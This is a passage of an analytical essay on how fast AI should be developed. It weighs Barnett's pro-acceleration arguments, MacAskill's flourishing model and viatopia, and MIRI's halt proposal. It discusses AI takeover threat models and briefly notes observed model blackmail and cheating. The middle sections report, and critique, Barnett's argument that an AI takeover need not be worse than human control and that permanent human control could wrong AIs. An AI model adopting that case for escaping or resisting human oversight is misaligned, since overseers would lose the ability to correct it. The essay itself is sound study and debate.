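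Judging acceleration by its foreseeable effects means counting the foreseeable losses too. Mechanize describes its potential market as the $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. People alive today depend on those wages, so full automation would help them only if the new wealth reached them in some other way. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* reports that Barnett, asked whether automating all labour was ethical, replied that a much wealthier society "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". His reply is about the total effect on society and leaves open who would get the new wealth.

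The largest benefit on Barnett's list, a life lasting centuries, is a long-range forecast. A world that AI systems govern badly for centuries is also a long-range forecast, so it would be one-sided to count the extra years and dismiss the bad government as speculation. Barnett himself argues that predictions of AI powerful enough to end ageing and of AI powerful enough to end humanity rest on the same assumption, so anyone who doubts one should doubt the other. One reader objected that this symmetry is imperfect, because a fairly limited system inside a nuclear command could cause billions of deaths without being able to cure anything.

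### Whether a delay harms anyone

Barnett regards laws that slow AI as harming everyone whose cure comes too late. A critic answered that the disease kills those people, and that failing to prevent a death is different from causing one. People sue a factory whose fumes give them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure. If causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, a death during a delay does not simply offset an expected death from a launch.

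Barnett replied that someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head harms the patient, and that a government likewise harms patients when it forcibly stops companies from speeding up medicine. He agreed that choosing not to advance medicine is different. By that standard, a company that slows its own research harms nobody, so his objection applies only to compulsory delays. But governments often use force to stop people from endangering others. Whether AI companies are endangering others depends on how large the risk is, and the distinction between harming and failing to help does not determine the size of that risk.

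### If AI systems replaced humanity

Barnett aims his other argument at people who follow "Astronomical Waste" and put safety far ahead of speed. It has four premises.

1. An impartial utilitarian counts well-being equally, whoever has it, human or artificial.
2. The case for putting safety first assumes that a catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future.
3. AI systems that killed or sidelined humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation and spread through space.
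4. Nobody has given good evidence that this civilisation would be worth less than one under human control.

Barnett concludes that an AI takeover differs morally from an asteroid strike, which would leave no civilisation at all. He also concludes that an impartial utilitarian needs some further reason to prefer human successors over AI ones. He still considers the death of everyone alive a moral disaster, but that loss falls on existing people, who he thinks also have much to gain from faster AI development.

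How much would an AI-run civilisation have to be worth for the argument to succeed? Write r for its value as a share of the value of a human-run one, and Δ for the amount by which a year's delay reduces the probability of a takeover. The delay then gains Δ × (1 − r) of the future's value. Against this, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has often debated Barnett, puts the direct cost of a year's delay at about one part in 10 billion of the resources humanity could ever reach. For an impartial utilitarian, delay is worthwhile as long as

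Δ × (1 − r) > 1/10,000,000,000.

If a year of safety work lowers the probability of a takeover by half a percentage point, the delay is worthwhile as long as the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one by more than one part in 50 million. Even if it were 99% as good, the benefit of the delay would far exceed the loss. Barnett therefore has to show either that the best estimate of r is almost exactly 1 or higher, or that nobody can make a useful estimate. Showing that AI successors might lead valuable lives is not enough. He argues for the second option, saying that an AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than ours and that people should suspend judgment.

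If the argument succeeds, it removes a reason for delay. But by the same figure, the gain from speed is too small to justify haste, so the case for haste still has to rest on the benefits to living people.

Barnett asked, "Tiny compared to what?" He argued that the gain from speed is small only compared with an action that has lasting and predictable effects. If safety research merely changes which values prevail for a while, its effects may fade too, and people should then compare the near-term effects of safety research and acceleration. He added that acceleration might also have lasting effects, for instance by favouring larger populations, which total utilitarians want. Greenblatt replied that it obviously matters a great deal whether humans or AI systems hold power through the transition, even if people dispute which is better. He agreed that nobody in the exchange had compared the long-run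 effects in any detail.

I think Greenblatt has the stronger argument about the size of the effect, if not its direction. Barnett's third premise describes AI systems taking over and then running civilisation across space, which would be a lasting effect.

### Would the successors be conscious?

Utilitarians who care about happiness will see no value in a civilisation without experiences. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives several reasons to expect sophisticated AI to be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it may not be rare. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by the way a mind processes information, which a computer could also do. For utilitarians who care about satisfied preferences, consciousness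 may not be necessary for a civilisation to have value.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, was less confident. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to guide that learning. A separate training procedure adjusts an AI's network from outside, and the network does not receive the reward as something it could feel. Feelings may thus have evolved to solve a problem that engineers do not have. Shah gave perhaps a 20% chance that something like this is right, and called the number very made-up.

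If people kept control of AI, they would probably also run vast numbers of AI systems, built with technology similar to that of the AIs that might otherwise have taken over. If the systems under human control were conscious, the others probably would be too. If neither were conscious, the human-controlled future would still contain conscious humans. Doubt about AI consciousness therefore favours human control, by an amount that depends on how many people there would be.

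### Whose aims would produce more value?

Barnett thinks an AI system with strange goals could still have a good life. It might enjoy making paperclips, just as a person who longs for a luxury wristwatch enjoys getting it. He also expects AI systems to pick up many human moral concepts from the human writing they are trained on. Humans are not very utilitarian. They raise animals in factory farms, leave wild animals to suffer, and mostly want wealth for their own families. He argues that AI systems could therefore easily do better by utilitarian standards.

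Greenblatt objected that this focuses on the wrong activity. He expects most of the value in a distant future to come from those who deliberately set out to create good lives, because deliberate effort can create far more value than an economy produces by accident. In his view, the comparison between humans and AI systems should therefore depend on which are more likely to make that effort. He thinks thoughtful humans would move towards views like his as they reflected, and he expects less agreement from AI systems that had seized power.

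Shah offered a toy model with a million possible sets of values, of which humans hold 1,000, including utilitarianism. If AI served all human values equally, utilitarianism would get a thousandth of the resources. If unaligned AI systems instead held S sets of values drawn at random from the million, utilitarianism would be among them with probability S/1,000,000 and would then get a share of 1/S, so its expected share would be one in a million. In this model, the aligned future is a thousand times better by utilitarian standards.

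Barnett rejected the random draw, arguing that creating many good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of conscious beings might arrive at. He also pointed out that human values change between generations, and that utilitarianism barely existed as a doctrine 500 years ago. Shah answered that people probably become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and that he has more in common with future humans, who will share much of his background, than with AI systems.

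Neither Barnett nor Shah offers measurements, and Shah's factor of a thousand comes from his assumptions. Shah agreed that making AI share human preferences could do harm from a total utilitarian view, but he objected that such deep uncertainty doesn't support Barnett's opposition to a pause.

One reader argued that this uncertainty is a reason to keep humans in control, because they could still hand over if they later learned that AI successors would be better, whereas a takeover may be impossible to reverse. Barnett considered this unfair to AI because it trusts human values to make the choice. He added that today's humans will die and be replaced anyway, either by their children or by AI. His reply has some force if people would never hand over control, whatever they learned. But for an impartial utilitarian, waiting a year loses one part in 10 billion of the future's value, so even a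 small chance that humanity would learn something and act on it justifies the wait.

### AI systems with interests of their own

If AI systems can be well or badly off, the pace of development affects them too. Barnett expects many future systems to be conscious and sees no reason to think they deserve life and liberty less than humans do. He hopes they will gain legal rights, take jobs and own property. He thinks a law that kept AI systems permanently under human control could wrong them.

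A darker possibility is that AI systems will suffer on an enormous scale. A reader of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* pointed out that they would probably spend much more time working than enjoying the results, and that fear and stress might be useful in a clever worker. Software is also easy to copy, so a company could create millions of miserable workers before anyone recognised their misery. This could happen whether humans or AI systems were in charge. Barnett himself observes that when people create conscious creatures, they mostly do it to use them, as with the animals they eat.

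Such suffering could make r negative, which would make a takeover worse than an asteroid strike. Suppose an AI-run civilisation has a 75% chance of being as good as a human one and a 25% chance of containing an equal amount of suffering instead. Its expected value is then half that of the human one. If suffering counts three times as heavily as happiness, the expected value is zero.

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could justify delay in this way, provided the delay made suffering less likely. Researchers would have to use the time to find out which systems can suffer, and lawmakers would have to protect those systems. The hope that AI systems will have wonderful lives gives an impartial utilitarian much less reason to hurry, because a year's wait postpones those lives without preventing them. On a person-affecting view, happy systems that nobody has yet built have no claim to exist, but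 a system that was running and suffering would have a complaint.

### Attachment to humanity

Some of Barnett's critics accept his description of them. One wrote that he values the continuation of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that killed everyone, and is happy to say so. Others told him that they care about what humans care about and have no obligation to be neutral between species.

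Barnett calls this goal speciesist. He compares it to a nationalism that puts the nation above its people, because pursuing the goal could mean sacrificing billions of living people to preserve the species. To test how much people care about the species, he imagines two futures. In one, everyone enjoys a century of utopia and dies painlessly, and then sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone endures two hellish years and dies in pain, and then new humans take over. He suspects that most people would choose the future with the aliens.

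They probably would, but the example changes what happens to living people as well as to the species. A fairer test would give everyone now alive the same happy century in both futures and vary only who came afterwards. Anyone who still preferred human successors would have a real attachment to humanity, even if it did not outweigh everything else.

Barnett also can't easily call that attachment a mistake, because he does not believe in objective moral truths and describes morality as "anything we want it to be". He grants that people may validly value the human species, but he rightly says they should not present this preference as a result of impartial utilitarianism. Someone who wants delay for humanity's sake can say so openly, but then has to decide how many present lives the delay is worth.

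### How much depends on low risk

Barnett admits that his case for acceleration "depends in large part on the risk being low". An AI takeover that killed everyone would kill the people he wants to have better medicine and more wealth sooner, and the possible worth of their AI successors would not compensate them. In one exchange, he estimated that his own chance of being killed by AI within 20 years was about the same as a 25-year-old American man's chance of dying from any cause before 45, which is 4.3%.

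Barnett's optimism is partly based on today's systems. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, November 2025) replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce alien drives, just as evolution gave humans tastes that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, while training adjusts every connection in the network, so its results should be much more predictable. They also argue that the bad behaviour people have observed, such as blackmail and cheating, looks human.

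That last point offers limited comfort, because a human with superhuman power could be extremely dangerous.

Barnett also hopes that people can supervise AI slightly smarter than themselves and then use it to supervise the next model. A commenter replied that researchers had tried such a chain with weaker models. As he recalled, it helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers.

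Finally, Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer as cars and aeroplanes did, as engineers find and fix the faults in successive versions. They think there is a long middle stage between harmless systems and ones that could conquer the world. They place Microsoft in that stage because it is hard to shut down but unable to wipe out humanity. But engineers need time to fix faults, and rapid progress shortens the middle stage. At the faster pace METR measured at Anthropic, engineers have about half as long as before to learn from each step before the next.

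## Flourishing after superintelligence: MacAskill's "Better Futures" and viatopia

Barnett's critics mostly assume that the future would go well if people kept control of AI. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025), a philosopher at the research nonprofit Forethought, thinks that even a rich humanity in full control of AI would probably lose most of the future's potential value. If he is right, decisions about how fast to develop AI should depend on what kind of society goes through the transition to advanced AI, as well as on whether anyone survives it.

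### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill treats the value of the future as the product of two numbers:

value = S × F.

MacAskill defines Surviving (S) as the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe, which in his model leaves a future worth almost nothing. Flourishing (F) is the share of the best feasible future's value that humanity achieves on average if it avoids such a catastrophe. The best feasible future is one better than 99.99% of the ways things could go.

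Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, figures that MacAskill says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would raise S to 100% and the future's value to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise the value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk, since 80% of 12.5% is also 10%.

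MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse define these percentages using gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than that future for certain. An F of 10% therefore implies that a 12% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than certain survival with whatever followed. Most people would recoil from that trade, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. They add that a gamble can be better in this sense and still be wrong to take, because it risks other people's lives.

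### Why a near-best future is hard to reach

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a future most people would call a utopia could still have lost most of its potential value through a mistake its inhabitants do not notice. In the future they imagine, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

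History gives some reason to take the idea seriously. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims did not see that these practices were wrong. By many moral standards, people today live with comparable failures. A cosmopolitan would mention the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases every year, and a religious believer might mention the spread of atheism. Tens of billions of animals live in misery on farms.

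An advanced society would have new ways to go wrong. A civilisation that stayed in the solar system might have less than a billionth of the value of one that filled the galaxy with flourishing lives, yet its inhabitants would not feel the loss. Digital beings may also come to far outnumber biological ones. Their lives may be much worse than they could have been if people own them like software. If digital beings can vote, they may soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster on any view that gives human values special importance.

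Engineers might also fill the future with minds that feel constant bliss but know nothing and love nobody. That future would be excellent if only happiness matters, but nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest thinking of the future's value as the product of many such factors, so that a low score on any one of them makes the whole future much less valuable. If there were ten factors and society achieved 90% of the best possible score on each, the future would be only 35% as valuable as the best one.

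MacAskill and Moorhouse's case is weaker for people who do not think that value keeps growing with size. Someone who thinks a future with a hundred billion happy people is about as good as possible would see no loss in leaving the galaxies empty. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that most plausible moral views are demanding in some way, including views on which value has an upper limit. But setting F at 10% is a philosophical judgment, and someone with more modest hopes could reasonably choose 50%, which would reduce the factor of 36 to 4.

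### Agreement or bargaining

Humanity could still reach a small target if enough people aimed at it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, MacAskill described two ways this could happen. One is convergence, in which most people with power come to hold the right moral view and care enough to act on it. Someone who doubts that objective moral truths exist can read "the right moral view" as the one they would hold after ideal reflection. *Better Futures* argues that convergence is unlikely.

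MacAskill has more hope for compromise, in which a small group with good values trades with everyone else. Suppose most people want long, comfortable lives near home, while a few want to build flourishing societies in distant galaxies. The majority could leave the galaxies to the few in return for a larger share of the solar system, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) lists some ways such bargains can fail. One group might extort concessions with threats. A majority might ban what a minority most wants to create. Two groups might each want as much as possible of the same resource for incompatible purposes, which leaves them little to trade.

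Compromise also requires widely distributed power, since people without power have nothing to offer in exchange. MacAskill disagrees with those who want one strong authority to guide the world through the dangerous years. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection. Past holders of absolute power include Stalin, Hitler and Mao, and he adds that a ruler whom nobody contradicts is rarely prompted to improve.

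### A waystation instead of a destination

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, a state of society from which a near-best future is likely, whatever that future turns out to be, rather than choosing the best future now. According to a footnote in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. On MacAskill's illustrative figures, today's world is at 8%.

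MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other goals, utopia and protopia. Utopians decide what a perfect society would look like and try to build it. Plato and many later writers described ideal societies that now look grim, and MacAskill expects our descendants to feel the same about any utopia we design. Protopians (the futurist Kevin Kelly's term) have no grand vision and solve the most urgent problem, then the next one. MacAskill sees much good in this approach but thinks it gives too little guidance when many enormous problems arrive at once.

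The difference matters for the pace of AI. A utopian who believed that only happiness counts might build a superintelligence to maximise happiness and hand the world over to it. A protopian who saw how many people die of disease might rush to build AI that could cure those diseases. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that avoiding lock-in to a bad future can matter more than getting such benefits quickly.

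Lock-in means that a society's values or institutions become so firmly fixed that later generations cannot change them. In the past, successors often changed course after a tyrant died, but AI systems could keep enforcing a tyrant's orders indefinitely. A democracy could also cause lock-in by handing over its decisions to AI systems with hastily chosen values.

A viatopia would keep the risk of catastrophe very low and would have the wealth, the knowledge and the ability to cooperate that almost any later plan would need. It would also preserve:

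- a wide range of possible futures
- people's ability and desire to reflect on their values
- public debate in which better arguments tend to win
- ways of deciding that let people achieve as much as possible of what they value
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn all this.

MacAskill calls his list provisional. It grew out of the "long reflection", an idea he and Toby Ord promoted earlier, in which humanity makes itself safe and then takes time to debate what the best society would be. He now regards the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", where many communities pursue their own ideals, and people can leave a community they dislike.

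The long reflection need not take long or delay superintelligence for centuries, because superintelligent AI could do an immense amount of thinking in a short time. But it does require that nobody uses superintelligence to settle the future before the debate is over.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, asked whether viatopia was a vacuous idea, since it amounts to saying that people who want a great future should first reach a state that leads to one. MacAskill conceded that it was "not the most substantive thing" and called it a framework for organising thought. The idea does count against handing the world to an AI with one moral theory. But two people who want viatopia can easily disagree about a pause, because the right choice depends on how they think a pause would affect the distribution of power and the quality of public debate.

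### Fast now, slow later

MacAskill opposes a general pause on AI capabilities now but favours slowing down, or even stopping for a while, once AI systems are doing AI research. Progress may be fastest then, and an AI takeover may become possible for the first time. By then, researchers could also study the last systems before the most dangerous ones and use them as assistants, and more governments would have noticed what was happening.

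He thinks an immediate ban on new training runs would do harm, even to safety. It would let China and less scrupulous companies catch up with a few leaders he considers surprisingly sensible. Manufacturers could keep making chips during the ban, so if anyone broke it, AI would start to improve itself on a much larger stock of computers, and progress would be faster than if there had been no ban. A limit on the number of chips seems more promising to him, though it too would let the laggards catch up.

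He would like faster progress in algorithms today for the same reason. Developers would then use up the easy improvements while there are fewer computers to run AI researchers on, and the later burst of progress would be slower and smaller. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise suggests starting the burst earlier to spread it over a longer period. Bostrom also recommends hurrying first and slowing down later, but for other reasons.

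MacAskill gave the interview before METR published its findings on Anthropic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the automation of half of machine learning researchers' labour as an example of a trigger for action. METR's findings do not show whether AI has reached that point, but someone who accepts MacAskill's reasoning should expect that the time to slow down will come soon.

Some of the delays he proposes would hardly affect AI development. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends delaying the large-scale use of space. The sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that seized resources in the solar system could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. States could agree to delay all claims to such resources and require international consent for travel beyond the solar system.

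New laws on space or on the rights of AI systems could also carry an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

These proposals should appeal even to people who want AI quickly for its medical benefits, because curing cancer does not require anyone to own resources in space. Delaying such ownership would deprive living people of very little compared with delaying AI itself.

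### Problems that cannot wait for superintelligence

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some problems will arise too early to be left to superintelligence. If superintelligence could solve every problem except its own safety, the best plan might be to make it safe, build it and then ask it what to do. The paper accepts this reasoning for some tasks, such as searching for new drugs, which AI will soon do far better than people. But a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country. The group would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could ask it to restore a fair balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before the danger of an AI takeover, because AI systems can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some.

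Other opportunities will close before superintelligence can help. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge when the rapid phase begins will probably still be in charge when it ends.

Countries racing to build superintelligence have a reason to agree to share power while the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of winning the race and controlling everything afterwards. It should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources, which would already make it enormously rich. Its rival has a similar reason to accept 80%. Once one of them has won, it no longer has any reason to share.

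A delay could give people time to deal with all these problems, but that depends on when it comes and what happens during it. A pause just before superintelligence would leave the intermediate systems in use, so it would not by itself prevent a coup. If one country pulled far ahead during a delay, it would lose its reason to make a deal.

The proposal to start the rapid phase earlier would also leave less time for the slow preparation that is needed, such as negotiating international agreements. Negotiations for Intelsat's permanent agreements began five years after the interim agreements, and the permanent ones came into force four years after that.

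### Would a later date bring a better future?

Forethought has tried to estimate how the date of advanced AI affects the future's value. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, MacAskill and a co-author each estimate how likely a near-best future is, assuming no AI takeover, if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, they multiply four probabilities, each of which assumes success on the earlier ones.

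| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered disease | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and bargain successfully | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **MacAskill's result** | **4.4%** | **6.8%** | **4.2%** |
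| **Co-author's result** | **21%** | **27%** | **16%** |

(The individual estimates are MacAskill's. For 2045, Forethought prints results of 4.3% and 14%, but the estimates multiply to the figures shown here.)

Both authors estimate that the outcome would be best if AI research were automated in 2035. If it is automated in 2027, progress will probably be sudden, institutions will be unprepared, and a few people could more easily seize power. By 2035, people would have had longer to learn about AI and use it in government. By 2045, China would be much more likely to lead. Both authors think extreme concentration of power is considerably more likely under Chinese leadership. They put the chance at about 50%, while MacAskill puts it at 10–20% under US leadership. A later date also leaves more time for a great war to break out before superintelligence arrives.

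The co-authors have little confidence in the numbers. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made 2027 the best date. Their results for 2027 also differ about fivefold, mostly because MacAskill thinks it is much less likely that people with good enough values will hold power.

The table compares worlds in which AI arrives at different times, partly because it is easier or harder to build, so it does not show the value of deliberately delaying AI by eight years. If AI is hard to build, it will arrive late and also improve more slowly afterwards, which gives institutions time to adapt. Deliberately delaying a technology that is easy to build would only postpone its arrival. Progress after that might be as fast as it would have been without the delay, or faster if companies had kept buying chips. China could still use the time to catch up,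 so a deliberate delay would probably keep the main disadvantage of waiting but lose part of the benefit.

### How a small change in quality can decide the matter

The survival-times-flourishing model extends Binder's rule for delay, although MacAskill does not take this step himself. For someone who cares about the whole future, a year's delay is worthwhile if

(yearly increase in S) ÷ S + (yearly increase in F) ÷ F > b,

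where b is again the yearly risk from dangers other than the launch, which S leaves out.

Ben, from the first section, expected a year of safety work to raise the chance of survival from 90% to 90.5%. If F is 10%, a fall to 9.94% would cancel that gain. If F rose to 10.06% instead, the benefit of the delay would roughly double. So Ben could be right about safety research but wrong to wait if the delay made a worse government or company even slightly more likely to end up in charge.

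Nobody can measure F to a hundredth of a percentage point, or even say with confidence whether it is nearer 5% or 50%, so the goal of flourishing cannot settle in general whether delay is good or bad. People who hold that goal have reason to ask who would lead after the delay, what those leaders would have agreed by then, and whether the public would have gained or lost power over them.

How a delay comes about matters for the same reason. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that a country with a large lead could slow down at the crucial time without losing it. For example, it could stop its companies from pooling their computers, a step that would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. But such a country might become far too powerful, and even a democracy could turn into an autocracy once it no longer needed its citizens as workers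 or soldiers. He therefore prefers a lead that several companies share under strong safeguards, a coalition of democracies, or a project that includes the whole world.

He recognises that these are hard to achieve. Each country has an incentive to break a promise to go slowly, and software research is hard to monitor. He is more hopeful about the leaders' own interests, because they could easily lose power in an economy that doubled every six months. Each side would probably also find out if the other sped up, so both could make and repeat small promises, such as a yearly limit on new power stations.

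### When survival should come first

Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites a 1% risk of extinction this century from a survey of expert forecasters, about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus, and Ord's 16% for all existential risks. Many people who work on AI safety think the risk is far higher, and MacAskill accepts that his argument fails if it is very high.

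The table shows how many times larger the gain from perfect flourishing is than the gain from certain survival. The general formula is [S ÷ (1 − S)] ÷ [F ÷ (1 − F)].

| Chance of survival | F = 10% | F = 50% | F = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 171 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 36 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

With an F of 10%, flourishing has more room for improvement unless the chance of survival is below 10%. So MacAskill does not need to be an optimist about survival. He does need to be a pessimist about what comes after it. Some safety researchers think aligned AI would lead almost automatically to a near-best future, which puts them in the right-hand column, where survival matters more unless it is already nearly certain. (Supporters of an international halt want to keep survival apart from every other aim, whatever the figures.)

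The table also slightly understates the importance of flourishing, according to an argument MacAskill takes from Philip Trammell. A world that only just escapes catastrophe is likely to be badly coordinated or badly led, so its future will probably be worse than average. Saving it is therefore worth less than the average F suggests.

MacAskill says his argument concerns only what is best for the long-term future. He thinks people's obligations to those now alive generally favour work on survival. On a strictly person-affecting view, a subtle moral mistake by society in a thousand years hardly matters, except to anyone alive today who might live to see it.

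### Whether anyone can improve the distant future

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that a problem can be very large and still be impossible to do much about. Because of this, he can't rank flourishing above survival with any confidence, and he gives the two roughly similar priority. He replies that AI safety also looked hopeless a decade ago and became tractable because people worked on it. He also expects extra effort to achieve more where few others are trying. Forethought estimates that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone dies, but hardly anyone would pay to spare people in the distant future a moral mistake.

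The comparison with AI safety is only partly reassuring, because safety researchers can test whether a model deceives its users, but nobody can test whether a space treaty has raised F from 10% to 11%, and people may never find out. MacAskill expects many of his own proposals to turn out misguided or harmful on closer study. The most dependable ones, such as preventing coups, are good for other reasons too, so people can support them without settling how much they improve the distant future.

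The lack of public demand also affects what a delay can achieve. If governments slow AI down because voters are afraid of dying, they may not use the time to spread power more widely or to decide what digital minds are owed unless someone presses them to.

### Who are "we"?

A reader of MacAskill's newsletter objected to his talk of where "we" should be heading. The reader wrote that most people are unwilling or unable to have that discussion, and that even the thoughtful ones agree on nothing important, so hoping for consensus is utopian. Another commenter, charbel raphael, liked the idea of viatopia as a shared aim but warned that shared values usually come from history rather than design, though he thought the UN Charter had created some common ground.

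MacAskill argues that people can agree on procedures while they disagree about goals. He admires the convention that drafted the American constitution, where about 40 people debated for three months and produced a system that later generations could amend. But that constitution also protected slavery, which the country abolished only after a civil war. The example suggests that a procedure can lock in the interests of the people who design it, even when later generations are formally free to change it. A delay in developing superintelligence would be more valuable if it gave a say to people who now have none than if it gave the same few executives and officials more time to talk.

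Viatopia also isn't neutral between all the parties. MacAskill describes it as a guide for the transition to superintelligence, so it offers little to people who want a good future without superintelligence.

### Futures worse than extinction

In MacAskill's model, a catastrophe leaves a future worth roughly nothing. Some futures in which we survive could be worth less than nothing, for instance if a cruel regime became permanent or companies ran vast numbers of suffering digital minds. F is an average over the futures in which we survive, so if the bad ones are likely enough, F falls below zero and raising the chance of survival would do harm.

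Even a fairly small chance of a terrible future could make the expected value of survival negative. Suppose an ordinary surviving future is worth 10% of the best one, while a terrible future would contain as much suffering as the best would contain happiness. If suffering and happiness count equally, the expected value is negative once the chance of a terrible future exceeds about 9%. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering deserves 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, which lowers the threshold to between about 1% and 2.4%.

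He nevertheless thinks working to make good futures better is probably the higher priority, though he is far from certain. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they deliberately create bad ones, and he notes that many who work on preventing extreme suffering have concluded they do not know how to reduce it.

A delay could reduce the danger if legislators used it to decide which kinds of digital minds companies may create. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, for example, that any sentient digital mind should be able to refuse a task for good reasons and to say it wants to leave its situation. But a delay would increase the danger if it gave a cruel government time to take the lead in AI.

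## Survival first: the proposal for an international halt

MacAskill wants people to start working out what kind of society should go through the transition to superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments must stop the transition first, because superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, published a draft treaty for a worldwide halt in November 2025.

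### Why other questions have to wait

People often ask whose values a superintelligence should serve. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a problem they would love to have. Nobody can yet reliably give an AI any chosen goal, so agreeing on the best goal would not help. They advise world leaders to decide now whether to rush ahead, and to discuss a superintelligence's goals only if someone learns to build one safely.

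Yudkowsky and Soares also think it is dangerous to discuss the uses of superintelligence now, because doing so makes it look like a prize. A government that expects the first builder to decide the world's future has a strong reason to race. They compare superintelligence to a suicide button because they think whoever builds it will die along with everyone else. They write that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity".

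Yudkowsky and Soares have a proposal for later, which they call coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would look for what all living humans would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. Neither author claims this is ideal, and both would consider it foolish to let a debate about it delay a halt.

The argument for a halt depends more on a belief about the danger than on an unusual goal. If superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, people who wanted new medicines, a flourishing future or a national lead should all oppose it, because none of them would get what they wanted. If the risk is low, these goals conflict again, and someone who puts survival first has to decide how much of the other goals to sacrifice for it.

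A halt also affects other aims, because somebody has to run it. MIRI's draft would put the United States and China in charge, which matters to anyone who, like MacAskill, cares about how widely people share power.

### What the halt is for

Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes their colleague Rob Bensinger, who accepts that humanity could wait too long but thinks it is far more likely to wait too little.

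The delay is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible in principle but far beyond today's researchers. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they compare these researchers to alchemists, who could feel sure they knew how to make gold when they did not. Scientists usually discover such mistakes through failed experiments, but a failed experiment with superintelligence might kill everyone. They also doubt that AI can do the research for us, because an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be clever enough to be dangerous, and people who don't understand the problem could not check its answer.

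Yudkowsky and Soares think the most promising plan is to make some humans smarter, to a level one or two steps beyond Einstein. Such people might notice when they were fooling themselves, and they would still have ordinary human emotions and motives. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in well-designed institutions. They accept that others may reasonably fear a power grab.

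Proposed methods for making people smarter include selecting embryos, editing genes and connecting brains to computers. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* also mentions that if smarter people made medicine advance faster, there would be less reason to risk building superintelligence. In Bostrom's model, too, better medicine makes it best to wait longer before building superintelligence.

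The blogger tsvibt (2025) argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that human intelligence amplification would probably reduce existential risk, because making people less intelligent would not reduce it and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one. The argument is weaker if nobody has stopped AI development, because smarter people could also build dangerous AI sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by putting the halt before amplification.

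Enhancement would be slow, because even a child from an embryo selected in the first year of a halt would take about 25 years to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the enhanced researchers to need years or decades more after that, and they say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. They are happy to cooperate on a halt with people who oppose enhancement.

### What the draft agreement bans

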